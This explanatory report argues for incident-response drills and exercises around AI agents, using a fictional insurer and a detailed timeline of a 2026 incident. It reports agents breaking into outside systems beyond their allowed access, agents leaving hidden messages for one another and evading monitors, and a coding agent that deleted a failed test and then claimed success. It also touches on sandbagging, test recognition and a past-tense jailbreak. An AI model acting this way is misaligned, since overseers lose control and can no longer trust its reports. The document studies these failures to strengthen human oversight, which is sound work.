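An imaginary bank handles 200,000 payments a day. Its AI holds 2,000 of them as possible fraud, and staff can check 2,500. The fallback is an older set of rules that holds 10,000, so with the AI off, 7,500 payments are still waiting at the end of the first day. About 96 percent of the day's payments have gone through or been checked, but those still waiting could include a customer's house purchase. The bank could loosen the rules until they hold only 2,500 payments, but then more fraud would get through. A drill makes executives choose between delaying payments and letting more fraud through, and record who made the decision.

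A single bank can't rehearse the more worrying case, in which many banks lose the same supplier at once and all turn to the same backup. Each bank's plan may be sound on its own, even if the backup supplier has capacity for only a few of them. A regulator could test this by running the exercise for all the banks together and asking the backup supplier how much extra work it would accept. This is a stronger reason for the committee's request than the lack of scenarios, because individual banks can write scenarios themselves.

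### Making the off switch a legal duty

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress on July 23, 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. Developers would also have to report incidents and keep forensic records. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, with steps that match the severity of the incident.

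Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would impose fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking a switch and $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. The sponsors cited the break-in at Hugging Face, but they didn't write the bill in response to it. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

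Lieu argues that in June the government had to improvise with a trade law that offered no step between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He is partly right, but the order covered only foreigners and became a total shutdown because Anthropic had no finer control. The players in RAND's crisis exercises, who wanted to switch off only the riskiest machines, would have faced the same difficulty. Even if a law authorizes a partial shutdown, someone has to build the means to carry it out.

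Events in June also showed that a developer can switch off a model on its own service within hours, without any such law. Copies that run elsewhere, such as open-weight models that people have already downloaded, are harder to switch off. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that experts doubt whether anyone could turn off all AI systems. Even a company shutting down its own agents may need several attempts or steps, and OpenAI's shutdown in July 2026 happened in stages.

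The bill could also make sudden outages more likely for customers. A company facing penalties of $20 million a day has a strong incentive to comply with an order before contesting it, and Forrester warns that a supplier may be legally barred from giving notice. The sponsors' summary lists duties for developers but none for the hospitals and banks that would lose the service, and it doesn't mention rehearsing the switch. An annual drill that timed the shutdown would give officials better evidence than a company's assurance that the switch exists. None of this is imminent, since Curi found in October that AI company executives saw no chance of regulation passing then.

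### What a live drill costs

A shutdown drill done on paper would take six people at Calder about an hour and would not delay any customers. It would show whether the staff agree on who may stop the agent, but it would probably miss faults like the two Kondratiuk found, which appeared only when somebody ran the workflow.

Stopping the live agent for an hour would leave about 340 claims waiting, which the agent could clear the same day. But an hour makes the fallback look better than it is, because people can hurry for that long and nobody needs the agent's evening report yet. Calder should treat the share of work sustained in that hour as an upper limit on what the fallback could sustain in a longer shutdown.

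Some live tests are easy enough to repeat often. Calder could cancel and restore the agent's login every month, late in the day when few claims are coming in. Every quarter, it could run a week of old claims through a second supplier's model with payments disabled. Stopping the agent for a whole working day is harder to justify because it would delay 3,400 claims.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely a long outage is. Suppose Calder learns from the drill to let older software approve broken windshields and other simple claims, so that its fallback handles 40 percent of claims instead of 15. In an outage of twelve weekdays, 1,000 fewer claims would join the queue each day. If one claim waiting overnight counts as one day of delay, this would save 78,000 days of delay, while the drill causes 3,400. The drill would then prevent more delay than it causes, on average, if the chance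 of such an outage before the next drill is above about 4 percent.

A hospital can't add up delays this way, because one patient with an untreated brain bleed may die while a hundred others wait without harm. It is better off hiding the AI's ranking from most of its radiologists for two hours than switching the tool off for everyone for a day.

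## What AI companies rehearse, and the July 2026 incident

The companies that develop the most capable AI models have published much more about how they test those models than about how their staff practice for an emergency. OpenAI promised yearly drills, then gave them a lower priority. In July 2026 its staff had to respond to a real emergency, and the company has described in unusual detail which parts of the response went wrong.

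### From yearly drills to red-teaming

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a December 2023 policy on catastrophic risks from the company's models, made a committee of safety leaders responsible for calling safety drills and recommended at least one a year. OpenAI wanted staff to build "muscle memory" by practicing default responses to emergencies it could foresee. It also wanted to find out whether those responses would hold up under "the pressures of our business or our culture". The second aim was a good reason to hold drills, because anyone who stops a test at an AI company delays a colleague's work.

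Sixteen months later, the change log of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) included the entry "Deprioritize safety drills". OpenAI explained that it was turning to "a more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming its safeguards and assessing their effectiveness. Automated attacks can run every night, while a yearly drill teaches only the people who attend, and the models may have changed twice by the next one. But such red-teaming usually tests whether a safeguard blocks an attack or sets off an alarm, not how the person on call responds.

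OpenAI still runs some exercises. In October 2026 a spokesperson told Axios reporter Curi that the company holds "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which sounds like tabletop exercises. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi describes private planning at these and other AI companies that is mostly about politics. Executives imagine a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water, and work through the public revolt that follows. They assume that Democrats would move fast to shut AI down, and focus on educating members of Congress before that happens.

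A company has good reason to plan for a revolt, and its lobbyists may need the practice. But a revolt scenario starts after the harm is done, so it gives no practice to the engineer who could have prevented that harm.

The law adds some pressure to prepare. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices match California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to report such incidents to the state. Companies that sign the EU code agree to report serious incidents to European regulators. These reporting duties only help once someone at the company has recognized an incident, which OpenAI had trouble doing in the summer of 2026.

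### The record of the response

The agents in the July incident were taking ExploitGym, a published test of hacking ability that OpenAI ran on its own models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those tasks left messages for one another in an internal software store, then looked for the answers on other companies' computers.

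The table follows the dates in OpenAI's technical report, which uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| Saturday, June 27 | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that the run doesn't have to stop. |
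| Saturday, July 4, to Monday, July 6 | Agent traffic knocks out the software store. Responders find an administrator-level intrusion and rebuild the store. |
| Tuesday, July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| Friday, July 10, to Monday, July 13 | Agents collect exposed Hugging Face credentials and break into the company's systems. |
| Thursday, July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. |
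| Friday, July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. |
| Sunday, July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own network. Responders begin stopping ExploitGym. |
| Monday, July 20 | The two companies compare stolen credentials and connect their investigations. |
| Tuesday, July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident. |
| Thursday, July 23 | Staff report that they have shut down everything running the research model's family. |
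| Saturday, July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. |
| Wednesday, July 29 | Staff find and shut down one more saved version from the same family. |

### What two groups saw and the leaders didn't know

By July 5, two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board. One team noticed it in late May, and on June 27 the responders who traced the security alert found agents using the software store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. But the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the board or what it meant that agents were talking to each other.

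On August 26, OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. It went slightly further in the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), writing that they "should have". Outside critics were harsher. The security expert Jake Williams, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called one of OpenAI's oversights "nothing short of negligence" because the company already knew that agents were targeting the software store.

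The June 27 advice is easier to understand if we set aside what happened next. In ExploitGym, agents try to break into software, so an alert about suspicious network activity during the test might look like a sign that the test was working. Whether the advice was careless depends partly on how many harmless alerts the same staff had already investigated that month.

A tabletop exercise could have exposed the missing connection between these groups. The facilitator would give a researcher a transcript in which one agent leaves a note for another, and see whether the researcher tells security. Later, the head of incident response would have to decide whether to restart a damaged system, and would know about the note only if it had been passed on.

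The suggested scenario relies on hindsight, since few planners in the spring of 2026 would have thought of agents leaving each other notes. But the ROME team had already described an agent whose misbehavior first appeared as a firewall alarm, so a planner could have written a scenario about odd agent behavior that looks like a security problem. Any such scenario would have tested the same route from researchers to responders, and could plausibly have revealed that the route was missing, even if nobody foresaw what the agents would do with their message board.

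### A repair and a quick restart

The July 5 response was competent as a response to a break-in. Staff took the software store offline, preserved its contents, canceled the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness the agents had used. They reported the weakness to the store's developer the next day. Rebuilding the store erased the message board as a side effect.

Hacking tests resumed on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. OpenAI had fixed a weakness in its software, but the agents still had tasks they couldn't solve and still tended to look for help elsewhere.

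Many exercises would end when the team repairs the system. To test a restart, the facilitator should let the story run another two days and ask who approves the restart and what evidence they have that the cause is gone. A later inject could report that the system has done the same thing by a different route.

Judging this response relies less on hindsight than judging the events of May. The responders had found an administrator-level intrusion and had canceled the agents' own credentials, so they evidently knew that agents were involved. A rule requiring an explanation of the agents' behavior before a restart would have raised the right question. It still might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents next got out through a weakness that nobody at OpenAI knew about.

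### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face first noticed the break-in through monitoring software that uses AI to sort security signals. The intruders had moved through its systems over a weekend. Afterward, the company changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

When OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on July 17, it was asking as a possible victim. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's software store and the same outside storage account. If they had those details by July 17, one exchange of technical evidence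 could have connected the investigations three days earlier.

Published accounts differ on who detected what. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", directly after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers. A reader could conclude that OpenAI had caught the break-in itself, although OpenAI also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. The technical report clarifies that the July 19 alert concerned OpenAI's own network, and that nobody at OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face until the next day.

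Writing for the security training organization SANS, its former research chief Rob T. Lee says Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI made contact. This is correct for the July 20 contact but omits the earlier customer inquiry. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates that inquiry to July 16, a day earlier than OpenAI does. Despite these differences, each company found the trouble in its own network, and OpenAI learned of the connection from Hugging Face's reply.

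A joint exercise could rehearse this by putting companies in separate rooms with different parts of the evidence. But if the organizers invite only two companies, the players will guess that their incidents are connected, which nobody knew on July 17. It would be better to invite four and link the incidents at only two of them. Each company would then have to decide what to ask the others and how much to reveal, and its lawyers should be there to raise objections.

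Even so, before July few people would have thought to write a scenario in which a worried customer turns out to be the source of the attack. A company can prepare for such a case without foreseeing it if its response plan includes checking whether any of the activity could be coming from the company itself.

### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

OpenAI's July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later.

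In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. They took control of one of the machines running the software store and created an administrator account. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 folders of software packages that agents had used for messages. For comparison, the agents at Hugging Face had needed less than 13 hours to go from one machine to administrator-level control of several groups of machines.

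Some of that time went into working out what the alert meant, which responders can't skip. A timed shutdown drill would measure the decision and the shutdown separately, so OpenAI could see which to shorten. The drill doesn't depend on hindsight, because it times the response regardless of what the agents are doing. At least one drill should take place early on a Sunday, because the alerts of June 27 and July 19 and the outage before July 5 all fell on weekends. A drill on a Wednesday afternoon, with everyone at their desks, would give a flattering result.

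A drill could also have tested the slow final stage of the shutdown. On July 23 staff reported that everything in the model family was shut down, but six days later they found another version that was receiving little traffic. An organizer who hides a spare copy before a drill, as in the Calder exercise, can check whether the inventory is complete without knowing how the model will behave. A drill on one small system would still understate the problem at a research company, where different teams may keep many saved versions of the same model.

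### When the AI refuses to help the defenders

Hugging Face first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with leading AI models hosted by other companies. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which helped them do in hours what would usually take days. They ran it on their own computers, which kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

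The evidence was also unusually confusing. According to Lee, it included the agents' musings and test code that looked exactly like hidden malicious software, so Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed, lists invented log entries among the signs of an attack by AI. Lee, who helped write the post-mortem, warns that most response plans are written for an attacker who pauses, gets tired and leaves real evidence.

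A tabletop exercise would almost certainly not have revealed the refusals, because somebody would have said "we'll have the AI go through the logs" and the discussion would have moved on. A functional exercise would have revealed them within minutes if the organizers had used real attack commands from an old incident, since cleaned-up practice logs would have passed through the filters.

The case for an exercise relies less on hindsight here than for the other gaps. Planners would only have needed to have analysts use their normal tools on realistic material, without imagining rogue agents. Hugging Face admits it didn't anticipate the problem and now advises other defenders to have a capable model checked and ready to run on their own computers.

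OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to a program that gives approved security teams fuller access to its models. Lee considers such exceptions a poor substitute for a fallback that the team has already tested. A drill could compare the two by measuring how long approval takes on a weekend and how long the analysts take to get the backup model working. Setting up a backup model will be harder for most companies than it was for Hugging Face, whose business is hosting AI models. An insurer like Calder might have to arrange in advance for a forensic firm to run one.

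### Three earlier break-ins at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations, three in all. The earliest cases dated from April, and Anthropic hadn't noticed any of them.

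All six runs were hacking tests in an environment run by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In four runs the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude broke into the real one, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run Claude published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed before the public registry's security software removed it about an hour later. In the remaining run, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

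The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 hadn't noticed either. Unlike at OpenAI, no alarm, outage or complaint had started a response that an exercise could have improved, so Anthropic would first have needed to find the problem.

The simplest check would have been to open a web page from inside the test environment. Anthropic had already written that Claude had no internet access, and chaos engineers routinely try to disprove predictions like that. The check did not require hindsight, and Anthropic acknowledges that careful validation beforehand would have helped. Anthropic and Irregular could also have met for an hour to ask who was responsible for sealing the environment and how they knew it was sealed.

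Noticing a break-in afterward would have been harder. Anthropic later wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some risky tests in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. With six bad runs among 141,006, a random sample of 1 percent would have had about a 6 percent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 10 percent about a 47 percent chance. A reviewer would still have had to recognize any bad run in the sample.

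Organizers could test this kind of review by planting a few staged break-ins among the transcripts and counting how many the reviewers report. Before July, a planner might not have thought to do this, because a test environment with only fictional companies seemed low-risk. Anthropic says it had to change that view as its models became more capable.

Anthropic responded quickly at first. It began its review on Thursday, July 23, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and had identified the three incidents by Friday. It notified Irregular and the affected organizations on Monday. The company may have needed the weekend to work out whom to call, but one victim's credentials had been exposed since the break-in. Staff could use a tabletop exercise to decide in advance who would call an outside organization to say that an AI model has broken into its systems, and whether that call could wait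 over a weekend.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. On July 30 it considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where "harness" means the software around the model. By August 31 it attributed them both to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, which explained away evidence that their targets were real and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. An organization whose response plan depends on how an incident is classified would have had to change plans partway through, so an exercise should sometimes make players do the same.

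### What OpenAI plans to practice

OpenAI's plan after the incident covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The incident response part addresses the confusion of May, June and July. OpenAI is setting severity levels for signs of misalignment, such as unauthorized messages between agents, and specifying which teams must respond at each level. It also promises to decide who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

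The plan doesn't commit to rehearsing any of this with staff, but it includes plenty of automated testing, in which OpenAI's models attack its research systems and other programs regularly check that controls work. That continues the policy of 2025. Anthropic's August post has a similar emphasis. In it, Anthropic describes a new monitor that can block an action and end a test, and asks outside partners to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, but doesn't mention response drills. Either company may hold drills without announcing them, and OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed exercises of some kind in October.

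The most promising change at OpenAI is that teams are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false positive. These alerts now page staff at any hour, and the company is working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

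That may well be true, but a page only gets somebody's attention. On June 27 the responders investigated the alert and correctly traced it to ExploitGym, and the run continued anyway. Under the new rule, a responder would have to decide whether an accurate alert with an innocent-looking explanation counts as a false positive. People do get such decisions wrong. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use longer than they should have been.

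OpenAI could test its time limit with the evidence from June 27. The organizers would change the names, attach the alert to a dummy test that is safe to stop, and page responders who weren't involved in the summer and don't know it's a drill. They would record whether the responders pause the test within 30 minutes and whether anyone tells the leaders about the message board. The series of drills should also include some real false alarms, because otherwise a team that pauses everything would get a perfect score.

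## What exercises find that tests of a model miss

Before July 2026, OpenAI could have tested how often its research model left a test environment to look for answers. But that test wouldn't have shown that on-call staff would let a suspicious run continue, or that the people repairing the software store didn't know agents were leaving messages in it. Another company running the same model might have stopped it in June.

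A model-level evaluation estimates how often a model succeeds, fails or breaks a rule. In an exercise, the organizers decide beforehand that something goes wrong with the AI, then watch to see whether people notice the problem, agree on what it means, have the authority to act, and act in time.

Testing a model covers only part of the risk. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) proposed evaluating AI in three layers: what the system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society and its institutions. For misinformation, a tester would need to know whether the system tends to get facts wrong, whether users believe it, and whether the false claims spread. An exercise also studies people and an AI system together, but when the people can't trust the system.

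### From misbehavior to harm

Suppose Calder Mutual, the fictional insurer, wants to know the chance that its claims agent will cause wrong payments in a given month. The agent has to misbehave, and then either nobody notices in time or somebody notices but fails to hold back the money:

P(harm) = P(misbehavior) × [P(undetected) + P(detected) × P(not contained once detected)]

Model tests estimate the chance of misbehavior, while exercises mostly examine the part in brackets.

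In an invented example, the agent misbehaves in 2 percent of months. Staff miss half of these episodes and fail to contain 40 percent of those they notice. The chance of harm in any month is then 0.02 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.014, or about one harmful month every six years. The table shows how this chance changes as Calder or its supplier improves.

| Situation | Misbehavior | Undetected | Not contained once detected | Harm |
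|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.014 |
| Misbehavior halves | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.007 |
| Staff contain more of what they notice | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| Staff also notice more | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0056 |
| All three improvements | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0028 |

Practicing only the shutdown has limited benefit. Even if staff contained every episode they noticed, they would still miss half, and the chance of harm would be 0.010. If they noticed more episodes but got no better at stopping them, the chance would be 0.0104. Improving both detection and containment would reduce harm more than halving misbehavior would. It is also easier for Calder than reducing misbehavior, because Calder buys its model from a supplier and can't retrain it.

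Stopping an agent can take much longer than detecting its misbehavior. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, links to an OpenAI report on an agent that used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. A test of the model might have revealed its tendency to do this, and a test of the monitor might have predicted the 15 minutes, but most of the delay came after the review began. The reviewers may have had good reasons to wait, and a drill could show what took so long. In the Calder exercise, where the agent wrongly approves six claims every ten minutes, the same delays would allow about 11 bad approvals before the review began and another 90 before the agent stopped.

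The formula treats harm as all or nothing, although stopping Calder's agent at 10 am prevents much more harm than stopping it at 3 pm. It assumes that misbehavior always does harm unless somebody contains it, but some episodes would do no harm anyway. It also ignores the harm done by false alarms, so a team that stops the agent at every unusual number would look excellent while thousands of claims waited. Changing one number in the table while leaving the others alone also assumes that the numbers are independent.

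### An AI that avoids detection

An AI that evades detection breaks this independence. Suppose half of the agent's misbehavior is clumsy and half is evasive, and staff miss 10 percent of the clumsy episodes and 90 percent of the evasive ones. On average they still miss half, so the chance of harm is still 0.014. The developer then trains away all the clumsy misbehavior. This halves the misbehavior, but the chance of harm falls only to 0.01 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.0094, not to the 0.007 in the table. If the developer's tests catch only clumsy misbehavior, the problem will appear to be gone.

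Assuming an evasive half is probably too pessimistic for now. Rein thinks current AI systems are still relatively bad at hiding misbehavior from human reviewers, since the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. But AI agents already sometimes try to hide misbehavior in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe evasion of monitoring in around 2 percent. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their changes.

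Rein advises protecting the software that records and displays an agent's actions as carefully as any other critical security system, because a hostile agent might tamper with it. An exercise can test whether staff rely on that software too much. The facilitator could give the team a log with an hour missing and see whether anyone compares it with the payment records, which the agent can't edit.

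Misbehavior can also go undetected without any concealment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth break-in by a Claude model to the three the company disclosed in July. It took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. The company's first search of its test records had relied on an AI agent and missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff found those runs while assembling records for METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

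Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe, which is reassuring about incidents of that kind. But Claude was checking for misbehavior by Claude. If the agent and its monitor share a blind spot, the monitor may miss the agent's worst behavior. Using another company's model as the monitor may only partly solve this, because separately developed models can share weaknesses.

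### Problems in the organization

The table sorts the problems that exercises tend to expose. Some of the examples come from real incidents, which expose the same problems but do more harm.

| Problem | Example | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear authority | OpenAI promised to specify who may pause an activity only after the July incident | Containment |
| Lost warnings | Two groups at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages, but the leaders of the response didn't know | Detection |
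| Hidden dependence | In a simulated earthquake, Google's plan for redirecting alerts relied on a system that was down | Detection and containment |
| Conflicting duties | In RAND's European exercises, officials had to consider acting against a company their government had funded | Containment |
| Missing tools | The AI models that Hugging Face first tried refused to analyze the attack logs | Containment |

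A careful audit could find some of these problems without an exercise. Reading Calder's plan would show whether it names somebody who can stop the agent, and a good inventory would list the systems that depend on the agent. Lost warnings and conflicting duties are harder to find on paper, because each person's instructions can make sense separately. Calder's security analyst has to copy the access records before canceling a stolen login, and the head of claims has to stop bad payments at once. These instructions conflict only when both people try to follow them at the same time. A test of the model can't reveal the conflict because neither person takes part in the test.

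A simple technical check can be enough to catch other failures that a model test would miss. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier, a program that screens for dangerous use. The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier. Testing the model alone wouldn't have revealed it, because it was in the software around the model. But an engineer could probably have found it without an exercise, by sending a forbidden request every week and checking whether the classifier caught it.

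### What only tests of the model can show

An exercise can't show how often an AI misbehaves, because the organizers wrote the misbehavior into the scenario. If Calder instead held four exercises a year with the real agent and waited for a misbehavior that happens in 2 percent of sessions, it would wait more than 12 years on average to see it once.

Measuring rare behavior takes a large sample. Zhang's 8,600 sessions are records of real use rather than a test, but they illustrate how precise an estimate from a sample that size can be. If the sessions were independent, a measured rate of 2 percent would put the true rate for similar work between about 1.7 and 2.3 percent. With a sample that large, researchers can also tell whether a new version of a model is better than the last one, which they can't do by comparing two exercises with different staff.

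Tests are also the way to find out what an AI can do. Testers can, for instance, let Calder's agent try to break into a sealed copy of the payment system. They can also try thousands of differently worded prompts overnight, which matters because researchers have got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

That example comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on advanced AI with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. They describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, and give three main reasons for it.

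Many tests don't measure what they are supposed to. A model may find the right answer to a multiple-choice question through a shortcut, which makes it look more capable than it is. In experiments, models have also deliberately underperformed.

Even a valid test score may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. In one study, researchers trained models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, though their scores on standard tests barely differed from those of more reliable models. In another study, models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous medical answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

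Tests can't cover every way a general-purpose model might fail, because nobody can foresee them all. Exercises cover even less, since each follows one scenario. But they partly make up for this by testing habits and knowledge that help in many kinds of incident, such as passing on a warning or knowing who can stop a system.

Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaved well only when it recognized a test, testers would measure too low a rate of misbehavior, however many prompts they tried. An exercise avoids this problem because it doesn't require the AI to behave naturally. But the participants know they are in an exercise, which causes other problems.

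### Monitoring in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer combines these kinds of evidence. The company argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low, up from "very low" in its previous report. Some of its claims are about the models, for example that they are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others correspond to the bracketed part of the formula and depend on monitoring, sealed environments and controls that block actions.

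Anthropic is less confident in those protections when misalignment is unknown and pervasive, which is where they would matter most. It considers catastrophic harm "somewhat likely" to be mitigated in that case, compared with "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known, or is hidden but appears only in certain situations. The distinction is sensible because the protections lack the independence described above, and a model that has hidden its aims from testers may also hide its actions from monitors. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of the report that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

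In March, METR (2026) had already written that its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report was over how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, since models that knew they were being evaluated might have weakened the results.

METR returned to the subject in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

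To estimate the risk of catastrophe, we multiply the formula's result by the chance that an uncontained episode could do catastrophic damage. METR's agreement depends mostly on this chance being small. If a more capable model raised it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the risk would be ten times higher even if training, monitoring and staff stayed the same. Anthropic would then have to rely much more on monitoring and response, which METR found weaker than they looked.

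Jurkovic and colleagues call METR's review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR says that the company made no redactions and that METR's conclusions didn't change. A document review can find weak arguments in a monitoring plan, but somebody would have to send an alert at 5 am on a Sunday to learn whether the person who receives it will stop a colleague's work.

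### Could a better test replace drills?

If a test could prove that an AI never misbehaves, the chance of harm in the formula would be zero. It might then seem wiser to spend on better tests than on drills.

A clean test result never shows that the rate of misbehavior is zero. If Calder's supplier runs the agent on 3,000 test claims and sees no misbehavior, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Calder handles 4,000 claims a day, so the agent could be making four bad decisions a day. To be equally confident that it makes no more than one bad decision in a million claims, which is Calder's volume in a working year, the supplier would need about three million clean trials. It might be able to run that many with simulated claims, but the result would hold only if those claims resembled real ones and the agent didn't recognize them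 as tests.

Things can go wrong even with a perfect model. A thief can use the agent's login, or a government order can cut off access to the model, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. A better-behaved Claude might have avoided Anthropic's four break-ins, but no improvement to the model would have corrected the configuration error that gave it internet access.

Some AI tools don't need a drill. If an AI only suggests subject lines for emails, the worst it can do is cause embarrassment, and a decent test is enough. Drills become more useful the more an AI can do without human approval.

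### Tests of the whole system

Another objection is that companies can already test much more than the model. They can run an agent with its real tools, permissions and monitors, and see whether an alarm goes off. Outside evaluators have also begun to look at this larger system. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered both the models and how the companies use and monitor the agents.

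Tests of a model cover much of what exercises examine. A test of the deployed system can measure how often a monitor catches a planted break-in and repeat this hundreds of times, while managers would not tolerate repeating an exercise that often. A test is therefore better than an exercise for finding out whether the software detects the problem.

Many of these tests end when the alarm goes off, though. If the testers go on to involve the engineer on duty, they are holding a game day, so the objection is correct and the only disagreement is about what to call the exercise.

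A company's test of its own system also tends to cover only that company. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could have learned from testing its own systems how long the two would take to realize they were investigating the same incident. Bengio and colleagues point out in their report that a small number of models now support applications in health care, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can spread to all of them. Calder may have tested its agent and its fallback thoroughly without knowing that its bank and its forensic firm use the same model. An exercise that includes both could reveal this as soon as the facilitator announces that the model is unavailable.

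### Using each method to improve the other

Records of real misbehavior are a good source of injects. In one of Zhang's cases, a coding agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced with a green check mark that the conversion was complete. At Calder, the agent could drop three difficult claims from a list of 40 suspicious ones, then report that it had reviewed all 40. Staff are more likely to encounter this kind of failure than a takeover, and an engineer who doubts that the scenario is realistic can read the original transcript. Measured rates of misbehavior also help planners choose among scenarios, although a rare event that could ruin the company may deserve priority over a common nuisance.

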